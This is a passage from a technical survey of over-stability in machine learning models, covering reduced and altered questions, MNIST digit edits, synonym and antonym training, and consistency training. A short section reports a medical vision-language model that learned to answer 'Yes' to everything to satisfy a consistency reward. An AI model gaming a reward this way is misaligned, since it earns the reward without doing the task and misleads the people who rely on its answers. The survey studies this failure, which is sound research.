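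g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where f(y | x) is the probability of the model's answer y for the full question and f(y | x₋ᵢ) is the probability without the word. To save time, they estimated this difference from the gradient.

Reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model's probability for the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. People's F1 score fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the reduced ones, while the model's answers stayed the same by design.

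The order in which words are removed can show which ones a model hardly uses. In one example, a passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it, the question doesn't specify a team, but the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. It had hardly used the team's name, the same failure that Welbl and colleagues exposed by replacing names.

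In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) trained RoBERTa on several tasks and then, among other changes, sorted the words of a sentence alphabetically. In natural language inference, which has three labels, the model gave 79.1% of the sorted sentences the same label as the originals, compared with 33.3% by chance. When judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, it kept the same label for 83.3%, compared with 50% by chance. A model trained only on shuffled sentences reached about 97% of the normal model's inference accuracy on ordinary sentences.

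A stable answer to nonsense does not strictly count as over-stability. The definition requires the correct output to change, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a meaningless sentence has no correct label. Their model still had to choose one of the usual labels, and they say that a reliable model would choose at random and with low confidence. It seems fair to require low confidence, but not always to require a random choice. The words of a hostile film review still suggest hostility after they are sorted, so repeating the label "negative" may be a sensible guess.

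We could instead extend the oracle with a label for invalid inputs, like the "garbage class" that Tramèr and colleagues allowed for digits. A model that can decline to answer but repeats its old answer would then be over-stable. Welbl and colleagues were more cautious and wanted grammatical questions, because it is unclear how a model should respond to unnatural text.

These experiments are still useful evidence about the cause. The good results after training on shuffled text show that models rarely need word order to do well on these tasks. A model that gave the same label to every order of the same words would label "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically, but an agreement of 79% doesn't prove that the model confuses any particular such pair.

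Reduction sometimes leaves an input that still makes sense. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second says that two men are dancing there. The model correctly labelled this a contradiction, with a probability of 0.98. When the second sentence was reduced to the word "dancing", the model gave the same label with a probability of 0.71. Most readers would see no contradiction, since the people in the first sentence are dancing, so this error fits the definition of over-stability.

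### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Current language models answer many questions from memory, without being given a passage to search. Researchers therefore test them for over-stability by slightly altering a well-known problem so that its solution changes.

For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple puzzles and school problems in Chinese and make the smallest change to each that would require a completely different solution. One problem asks when two cars will meet if they leave cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

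The researchers tested each model five times on 158 such pairs, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They then repeated the test, telling each model that the problem contained no mistakes and should be taken literally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
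| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The instruction addresses the objection that a model may take the altered condition for a typing error and solve the problem the user probably meant. Such corrections seem to explain part of the drop for o1 and GPT-4.5 but very little of it for DeepSeek-R1. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues observed that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

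The models did worst on 32 altered problems with no solution. Of the nine models in the main comparison, o1 scored highest at 13.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. Providing an example of another unsolvable problem, together with the instruction, raised GPT-4.5's score from 13.1% to 58.1% but DeepSeek-R1's only to 11.3%. GPT-4.5 could therefore recognise many of these problems as unsolvable once the prompt raised the possibility.

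The scores in this test measure how often a model was wrong, not how often it repeated the original answer. The English version of the car problem is a poor demonstration of the failure because it says that the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving toward each other. The Chinese version is clear, so the main results don't depend on the English wording.

#### Harder problems and repeated answers

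*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of changing a problem from the effect of changing the method it requires. The researchers took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a new answer but requires the same method. The hard variant is just as similar to the original in appearance but requires a different, harder method. The last column of the table shows how many of the wrong answers to the hard variants were the original problem's answer.

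| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant | Errors repeating the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

Across the 18 models, about 3–16% of the errors on the hard variants were repeats of the original answer. No model repeated the original answer on more than 18 of the 279 problems, or 6.5%. By the strict definition, over-stability therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop. A model can also fail on the hard variants just because they are harder than the original problems.

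But counting repeated answers misses cases where a model applies the old method and gets a new wrong number. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The sample is small, so the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

In one of their examples, ten people sit around a table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution required all three to sit together but ignored the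 order, so it gave the original problem's answer, 1/12. When the researchers repeated the question 20 times, the model was right half the time, so it could solve the problem, but not reliably.

#### Tests from 2026

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including some released that year, on genuine riddles and altered versions of them. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Every model did significantly worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest.

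Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all items correctly. If the two kinds of riddle count equally, as the averages suggest, it solved at least 82% of the altered ones. The severity of the failure therefore varies among recent models, and the scores of about 25% that Yan and colleagues found in early 2025 are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 perform.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. The variant changes the rules so that the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. This is over-stability in the strict sense, though the evidence comes from a single problem.

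*ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems so that the solver must find a different quantity, and calls it "answer anchoring" when a model still gives the original answer. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model first calculated −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and then gave the value of 100 − |−1| as 20 instead of 99. The model had evidently processed the new condition, since it reached the correct answer before replacing it with the familiar one.

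### Negation and other reversals

Negation can test for over-stability because one word can reverse a statement. Gupta and colleagues mention it as an edit that should change the label in natural language inference. It does so when the second sentence follows from the first, since its negation then contradicts the first. But if the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, the label stays neutral after negation. For example, "A man is walking" doesn't tell us whether he is tired, so "The man is tired" and "The man is not tired" are both neutral. A fair test has to leave out such pairs, or it will count correct answers as over-stability.

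Replacing a word with its opposite raises similar problems but has provided more evidence. Jia and Liang examined 100 AddSent failures of one system and found that 33 of the added sentences contained the opposite of a word in the question, often along with other changes. Changed names appeared in 75, but the difference partly reflects how often the program could change each kind of word. In *Sentence Smith*, embedding models had particular trouble with negations and antonyms. In Ismailov and Asanova's programming test, nearly half of the programs still solved the original problem after reversals such as "max" to "min" when the prompt kept its descriptive function name.

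These studies tested very different systems and counted different things, so their results can't be combined into a rate at which language models overlook negation. But the programming result suggests that the rest of the prompt matters. A function name that still describes the old task can lead the model to ignore the reversed word, and a user who changes one word of an old request may leave similar clues in the rest of it.

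### Matching words or remembered solutions?

Word matching is a better explanation of the AddSent results than memorised solutions. A system could not have learned that "Central Park" was the answer to the ABC question, because the program made that answer up. Jia and Liang also found two patterns in one of their systems that support word matching. The system was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question shared a phrase with the original paragraph. A run of four words from the question appeared in the paragraph in 41.5% of its successes but only 21.0% of its failures. The system also did better on short questions, with those of eight words or fewer making up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. In a short question, a single replacement removes much of the overlap between the question and the added sentence, so the sentence is less likely to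 mislead the system.

An experiment by Welbl and colleagues shows how training can produce this behaviour. Each paragraph in their training data contained only one possible answer of the right type. For a "how many" question, for example, the paragraph contained a single number. A model can learn to answer such questions by picking out the number, without using the rest of the question. They tested BERT on paragraphs with several candidates and compared it with a version trained on both kinds of paragraph.

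| Type of answer | F1, one candidate per training paragraph | F1, mixed training paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 80.5 |

The amount of training data was the same, so the difference must come from what the paragraphs required the model to learn. This matches Jacobsen and colleagues' argument about cross-entropy training on images.

The altered riddles and mathematics problems come without a passage, so a model can only match them to something it learned earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* provides the best evidence that memorisation causes errors here. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models reproduced the rest almost word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). A difference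 in general ability or difficulty would normally push both results in the same direction. The study did not control what the models had memorised, but the opposite effects are hard to explain in any other way.

*ReverseMath* provides similar evidence. Models repeated the original answer more often on older collections of problems, which are more likely to be in their training data, than on newer ones. But older collections also tend to be easier and may differ in other ways.

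The results of Huang and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Their problems came from both the training and the test portions of MATH. Developers are freer to use the training problems, so if memorising particular problems caused the errors, models should have done worse on hard variants of those problems. Models showed no consistent difference between the two sets. For example, o1-mini scored 79.3% on hard variants of training problems and 77.4% on those of test problems, while GPT-4o scored 37.8% and 41.7%. However, the test problems are also public, so models may have learned both sets. Huang and colleagues still concluded that models were mostly not reciting training text. They describe a looser kind of memorisation, in which a model applies a method it has learned without checking that it still fits.

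They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which in effect gives every model a perfect memory of both. With this addition, o1-mini solved 24 hard variants that it had previously got wrong, but failed on 24 that it had previously got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27. The original solution can therefore give a model a useful idea for one variant and mislead it on another, so memorisation can change many individual answers with little effect on the average score.

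Over-stability may also come partly from habits more general than memory of a particular solution. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Three frontier models gave answers they could not have derived from the altered examples. The models may have remembered the published solutions or relied on patterns from widely used languages, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

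Results on altered problems alone are weak evidence of memorisation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) recommends testing paraphrases as well. A model that relies on a remembered solution should keep its old answer when the meaning changes, but it may also fail when the same problem appears in unfamiliar wording. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found both failures. Models recommended switching in the reversed Monty Hall problem, and they did more than 20% worse on average when the researchers disguised classic probability puzzles but kept their structure. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle through the disguise.

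## Why reducing one failure can increase the other

The usual way to make a model less over-sensitive is to train it to ignore harmless edits. Training uses too many edits for people to check, so for images a limit on the size of each edit again replaces the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a limit forces a trade-off between the two failures, because some small edits change what a picture shows and some large ones don't.

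### One limit for every edit

The most common method of this kind, adversarial training, repeatedly searches for the edit within the limit ε that raises the model's loss the most, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the edited image its original label. If this works, the model gives the same label to every image within distance ε of the original.

Suppose the original is the handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, and that drawing the same 3 with thicker strokes changes 60 pixels. Training with a limit of 10 pixels doesn't cover the thicker 3, so the model may still misread it, which is over-sensitivity. Any limit high enough to cover the thicker 3 also covers the 5, so training teaches the model to read that 5 as a 3, which is over-stability.

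Tramèr and colleagues call the cause distance-oracle misalignment: a numerical distance puts an input of different meaning closer than one of the same meaning. A distance is aligned with the oracle only if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

for every input x, every x₁ with the same label as x, and every x₂ with a different label. In the example, the thicker 3 is at a distance of 60 and the 5 at a distance of 20, so the number of changed pixels is a misaligned distance.

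The same problem occurs with photographs. In one of the paper's examples, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. The ℓ2 norm of this edit (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is 19. Random noise with the same norm is practically invisible, so any ℓ2 limit that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

A better distance would solve the problem, but the paper proves that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If we had an aligned distance for handwritten digits, we could store one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the example with the correct label is closer than the other nine, so this classifier would never be wrong. Conversely, if we had a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance that is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs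 with different labels.

The lemma has limited implications because alignment is a very strict condition. It requires every 3, however slanted, to be closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. A distance can fail this condition and still be safe with a small limit. Over-stability is guaranteed only when the limit is large enough to include an edit that changes the label, so how much the trade-off matters in practice depends on how large the limits are.

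### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST by making small edits that change which digit people see. They measured size by the number of pixels that change (the ℓ0 norm) or by the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the ℓ∞ norm). For the ℓ0 edits, a program took 100 random test digits and altered each one as follows:

1. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of other digits, and find the result closest to the original.
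2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the scale, and divide these pixels into clusters.
3. Copy different combinations of clusters into the original, and keep the one that a generative model rates as the most plausible example of the new digit.

The successful edits changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ edits, the program moved every pixel toward its value in an image of another digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

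Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 edits succeeded in 55% of cases. The automated ℓ∞ edits succeeded in 21% of cases with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4, while the hand-made ones succeeded in 26% and 88% at the same limits. For 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label.

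The researchers then compared people's labels with those of six models, five of which are shown in the table. They counted a digit as changed if people's most common label differed from the original, even if fewer than 70% chose it. The middle column shows results from an over-sensitivity test, which searches for edits of up to 25 pixels that mislead the model. The last column covers only the ℓ0 edits that changed the digit.

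| Model | Still gives the original label after the search | Agrees with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| ℓ0-Sparse, designed to resist changes to a few pixels | 45% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS, which first turns every pixel black or white | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit | 40% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit | 0% | 56% |

Every hardened model agreed with people less often than the undefended one. With about 55 changed digits, the gap between 80% and 38% is far too large to be chance. However, agreement did not fall steadily as resistance to the search rose. Binary-ABS resisted the search best but agreed with people more often than ℓ0-Sparse did. The model trained with an ℓ∞ limit gained no resistance to this search, yet it agreed with people 24 points less often than the undefended model.

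A model can also disagree with people by choosing a third label, which isn't over-stability. The results for a certified model are clearer on this point. For 87% of the test digits, a mathematical proof guarantees that the model keeps the correct original label if no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On all 100 automated edits of this size, including those that failed to change the digit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

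These figures are what we would expect from a model that ignored the edits. People changed their label for 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that always repeated the original label would agree with them about 63% and 12% of the time. The proof correctly guarantees that the model's label won't change, but for many of these digits it should.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on changed digits. Even models trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The argument about a fixed limit doesn't explain this, since edits that small would rarely turn one digit into another.

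Training also made models over-stable to edits larger than those it protected against. A model trained with a noise limit of 0.3 correctly labelled 92% of digits after a search for harmful noise of that size, but only 7% when the noise could reach 0.4. Yet a model trained with a limit of 0.2 was more over-stable than an undefended model on edits of 0.3 and above. Training seems to have changed which image features the models used, not just how they treated edits within the limit.

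### Features that are too robust

Although the hardened models missed changes that people noticed, they labelled 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with "overly-robust" features, which predict the label within a dataset and survive large edits but don't determine what people see. These features are the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

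MNIST is likely to contain such features because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, before it classifies the digit. This removes most noise, so the classifier is rarely over-sensitive. But it can also remove grey strokes that people see clearly, so that a 1 and a 4 become the same image.

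Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to show how training can favour such a feature. A coin flip sets z to +1 or −1, and each input has d + 2 features that carry information about z. The oracle uses only the sign of x₁. The table gives the values for a dataset with α = 0.02, where α controls how often x₂ is misleading.

| Feature | Value | How often it gives the true label | Noise needed to reverse it |
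|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z/2 | 100% | More than 0.5 |
| x₂ | Usually z, otherwise −z | 99% | More than 1 |
| The other d features, added up | z/√d on average, each with random variation | 84% | Typically a little more than 1/√d |

The figure for x₂ comes from the formula

P(x₂ = z) = (1 + 1/k)/2.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ is right only 50.5% of the time, which makes it almost useless. But datasets leave out unusual cases, which the paper represents by setting k = 1 + α. With α = 0.02, x₂ is right (1 + 1/1.02)/2 ≈ 99% of the time.

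Suppose we train a model to keep its label under any noise of up to 0.99 per feature. Noise of 0.6 can turn x₁ from 0.5 into −0.1, so the model can't rely on x₁. It can rely on x₂, because noise of 0.99 reduces x₂ from 1 to 0.01 at worst and leaves its sign unchanged. A model that uses only x₂ is therefore right about 99% of the time if, as the training assumes, noise never changes the true label. But noise that reverses the sign of x₁ also reverses the true label, while the model keeps its prediction. An attacker could choose noise that makes the model disagree with the oracle on every input.

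The trade-off in this example is avoidable. With a noise limit of 0.4, x₁ can fall from 0.5 only as far as 0.1, so it keeps its sign. A model that used only x₁ would therefore be right under all permitted noise and would still respond when the true label changed. Over-stability arises here because the limit is too large and because the dataset makes x₂ look much more reliable than it is.

The paper also claims that the most accurate classifier for this dataset is over-sensitive because it uses the d weak features. This doesn't seem to follow, since x₁ alone gives the best possible accuracy, and a classifier that used only x₁ would withstand any noise below 0.5. The claim is plausible for a version suggested in a footnote, in which x₁ is hard to learn. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

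### Synonyms and antonyms

For text, a list of permitted word swaps usually takes the place of a size limit. Chen and colleagues tested SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms throughout training. They chose the synonyms by finding each word's nearest neighbours among word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which words occur. The distance between vectors is misaligned too, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors.

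They trained BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference (the MNLI dataset) and on recognising duplicate questions (the Quora dataset), then attacked the models in two ways. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The antonym attack could replace one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. A2T, the other method in the table, is ordinary adversarial training for text, which searches for synonym swaps that mislead the model. Each cell gives the success rate of the synonym attack, followed by that of the antonym attack.

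| Task and model | Normal training | A2T | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 36.6% / 57.5% | 21.7% / 56.5% | 10.6% / 63.3% |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 30.9% / 55.9% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 10.0% / 67.2% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 21.2% / 44.9% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 4.8% / 50.1% |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 18.9% / 40.5% | 13.0% / 42.4% | 4.9% / 46.1% |

SAFER made the models less over-sensitive and more over-stable in all four cases. For RoBERTa on inference, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for synonym swaps and rose from 56% to 67% for antonym swaps. BERT showed the same pattern on two other datasets. Training with smaller batches strengthened both effects. Accuracy on ordinary inference examples hardly changed for BERT and fell by only 1.6 points for RoBERTa, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how much more over-stable the models had become.

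The results for A2T are much less consistent with a general trade-off. It made synonym swaps less successful everywhere, but the success of antonym swaps barely moved in three cases and fell by almost 9 points in the fourth. A2T reduced over-sensitivity less than SAFER did, so a smaller cost is not surprising, but the trade-off doesn't predict that both failures will decrease together. (The A2T figures seem to come from single runs, whereas most of the others are averages of three.)

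The type of edit also matters. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER increased over-stability on the duplicate questions but had no significant effect on inference. Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, trains on synonyms and antonyms together, and it lowered both success rates in every comparison with normal training.

The antonym figures probably overstate over-stability, because nobody relabelled the edited sentences. The researchers left out pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change, such as neutral ones, but some of the remaining swaps must have left the correct answer unchanged. This affects the size of the figures more than whether they rose or fell, although SAFER might also have made models better at ignoring antonyms that don't change the correct answer.

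### Does the trade-off hold in general?

Mathematically, reducing one failure need not increase the other. Consider a model that takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs 10a and 0.1b. It is too sensitive to a and barely responds to b. Reducing the 10 to 1 fixes the over-sensitivity to a without changing the response to b. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues make the same point about linear classifiers in general. The most and the least that such a classifier can amplify a change can vary independently.

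Training against noise can even reduce one kind of over-stability, as Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). As in the earlier check on ResNet-152, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its internal values in the network, here at the second-to-last layer, resembled those of another photograph. In an ordinary network, the adjusted photograph again usually looked like the original, but in an adversarially trained network it came to look like the other photograph. When they allowed only small adjustments, the adversarially trained network's internal values for the two photographs did not match.

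Part of this result is expected, because small edits don't change the internal values much in a network that is robust to them. But the adjusted pictures resembled the other photograph even with no limit on the changes, which suggests that training had brought the network's features closer to what people see.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that the finding doesn't contradict theirs, because they study only a model's final label and edits of limited size. They are right, since a network can give two images the same label even when its internal values differ. But the finding counts against the broader claim that making a network less sensitive makes it more over-stable in every sense.

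Using MNIST also limits what the digit experiment shows. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a poor dataset for this kind of research. They chose it because no other dataset had models that resisted large edits, and they expected the trade-off to appear in photographs once models for them became robust enough. A limit of 0.4 is far larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that researchers often use for photographs.

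Even a limit of 8/255 allows some edits that change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Under a strong attack with this limit, the model classified 73.7% of 10,000 test images correctly, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. They judged an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were no longer valid, about 7% of the test set.

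For 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most of the people chose the same new label as the model. The edit had turned a picture of one thing into a recognisable picture of another. If we treat the people's answer as correct, the model was right to change its label, but the benchmark counted the change as an error. A model could get a perfect score only by being over-stable on these images.

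The study therefore supports the claim that the size of an edit to a photograph is an unreliable guide to whether the edit changes its meaning, but it doesn't show that the trained model was over-stable. Testing that would require people to judge the attacked images on which the model kept its label. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all 7,371 of those correctly. They report preliminary evidence that the edits made during training can be invalid too, in which case training would teach the model some wrong labels. The 7% figure is a rough estimate because there were only three human judges, all from the research team.

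This evidence supports a trade-off when the limit is large or when the permitted edits do not reliably preserve meaning. The evidence is weaker for small limits on photographs, where adversarial training also seems to give models features more like the ones people use.

### Consistency training in recent models

Consistency training can make a language model less over-sensitive by rewarding it for giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. The reward alone doesn't require the answer to be right, so a model can earn it by ignoring the question.

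Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, to keep its probabilities for "yes" and "no" the same when a question was reworded. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a second term to the loss that rewarded correct answers prevented this. Across 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that a paraphrase reversed fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%.

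Good accuracy rules out a model that always says "Yes", but a model can also score well by learning which answers are common. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested for this by removing the X-ray and asking the question again. Across five model configurations and two collections of chest X-rays, the models whose answers changed least when the question was reworded also most often gave the same answer without the image. Some of these models had received consistency training. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a similar combination for MedGemma-27B, a larger model of the same family.

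A trade-off would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that consistency training caused it. The models compared may also differ in other ways, and a model can give the same answer without the image because that answer is a sensible guess. A more direct test would replace the X-ray with one that requires a different answer, and compare the same model before and after consistency training.

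No direct test from 2025 or 2026 of this trade-off in text-only language models seems to be well known. *RoParQ* (2025) trained models on paraphrased questions and made them more consistent, but its consistency score measures only how much accuracy varies between paraphrases, so a model that always chose option A would get a perfect score. In the hospital experiment by Greiche and colleagues, adding irrelevant details to the prompt made GPT-5.6 Sol respond less to both the format and the facts. This resembles the trade-off, but the experiment involved no training.

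In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for much wider use of consistency training, but they also warn that it can produce models that avoid contradictions by giving unhelpful, overly cautious answers. They say it is an open question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it causes "harmful rigidity".

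## Training methods that address both failures

Jia and Liang tried to correct a model's errors by training it on examples like the ones it got wrong. They made these examples with AddSent, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph. The retrained model passed the AddSent test but failed a slightly different one.

### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang used the decoy sentences their program generated without correcting them, because correcting one by hand for every training question would have been too expensive. They trained one copy of the BiDAF system on the ordinary data and another on that data plus the examples with decoys. The table shows the F1 scores.

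| Test | Ordinary training | Training with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with the decoy moved and new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

For the last test, Jia and Liang put the decoy at the beginning of the paragraph and gave the program a new set of false answers. For a question about a person, the decoy now named "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model did almost as badly as the ordinary one. Jia and Liang concluded that it had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. They changed both features at once, so the result doesn't show how much each shortcut contributed.

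The model can identify decoys by their position or their false answers without comparing the names in the question with those in the decoy, which it had originally failed to do. The planted pixel in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment revealed the digit in a similar way. A good result after retraining is therefore convincing only if the test contains edits that differ from those used in training.

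### Opposite training signals

Researchers can reuse a training example's target output after an edit that preserves the input's meaning, but an edit that changes the meaning makes that target wrong, and they may have no replacement. For example, a program that inserts "not" into a chat message doesn't also produce a good reply to the new message. Niu and Bansal dealt with this by training dialogue systems to make the old reply less likely after such an edit, without specifying a new one.

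They worked mainly with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person chats about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. For the Should-Not-Change edits, they continued the usual training with the altered message as the input and the original reply as the target. For the Should-Change edits, they used this loss:

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ|sᵢ) + α Σ max(0, M + log P(tᵢ|aᵢ) − log P(tᵢ|sᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the original message, aᵢ is the altered one, and tᵢ is the reply to the original. (The paper omits the first minus sign.) The first sum is the usual loss, which falls as the reply becomes more probable after the original message. The second is the max-margin loss, which penalises the system if the same reply is nearly as probable after the altered message.

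Niu and Bansal set α to 1 and the margin M to 0.1. Since e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, the penalty disappears once the reply is about 1.11 times as probable after the original message as it is after the altered one. If the two probabilities are 0.020 and 0.019, the penalty is about 0.05, and it drops to zero if the second probability falls to 0.015.

A well-trained system already meets this condition for the real replies in its training data, so the penalty would have no effect. Niu and Bansal therefore replaced tᵢ in the second sum with the system's own current reply to the original message. These replies change during training, so the system keeps getting new examples to learn from.

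The table shows results for VHRED, one of the two systems trained. The F1 score measures how well the technical verbs in the system's reply, such as "install", match those in the real reply. Scores are low because most messages have many acceptable replies. Before this training, VHRED scored 5.94 on unaltered messages.

| Edit | Example | Altered messages, before training | Altered messages, after training | Unaltered messages, after training |
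|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | "want you to go" → "want to you go" | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | "Ben ate the carrot" → "Ben ate carrot" | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Replace words or phrases | "bought a bike" → "purchased a bicycle" | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | "How old are you" → "What's your age" | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Add grammar errors | A singular noun for a plural | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
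| Add a negation | "reinstall grub" → "don't reinstall grub" | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Use an antonym | "install Ubuntu" → "uninstall Ubuntu" | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

The score on altered messages should be high for the first five edits, because the old reply is still suitable, and low for the last two, negations and antonyms. Before training, those two edits made no significant difference to the score, so the system was largely ignoring them. Training lowered the score significantly for both.

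Training on all five Should-Not-Change edits together raised the score on unaltered messages from 5.94 to 6.74. People who compared 100 pairs of replies preferred the retrained system's reply in 49% of cases and the original system's in 28%. The system trained on negations won 34% of its comparisons and lost 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the other system, which used reinforcement learning, negation training raised the score on unaltered messages from 5.67 to 6.10. To check whether the max-margin loss alone could explain such gains, Niu and Bansal replaced the altered messages with random ones. Performance did not change significantly, so the gains seem to depend on the edits.

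A lower score after a negation shows that the new reply differs from the old one, but not that it is any good. In one example, a user advises against reinstalling grub, the program that starts the operating system. After negation training, VHRED said twice in one sentence that it didn't know how to do that, which counts as an improvement on the test.

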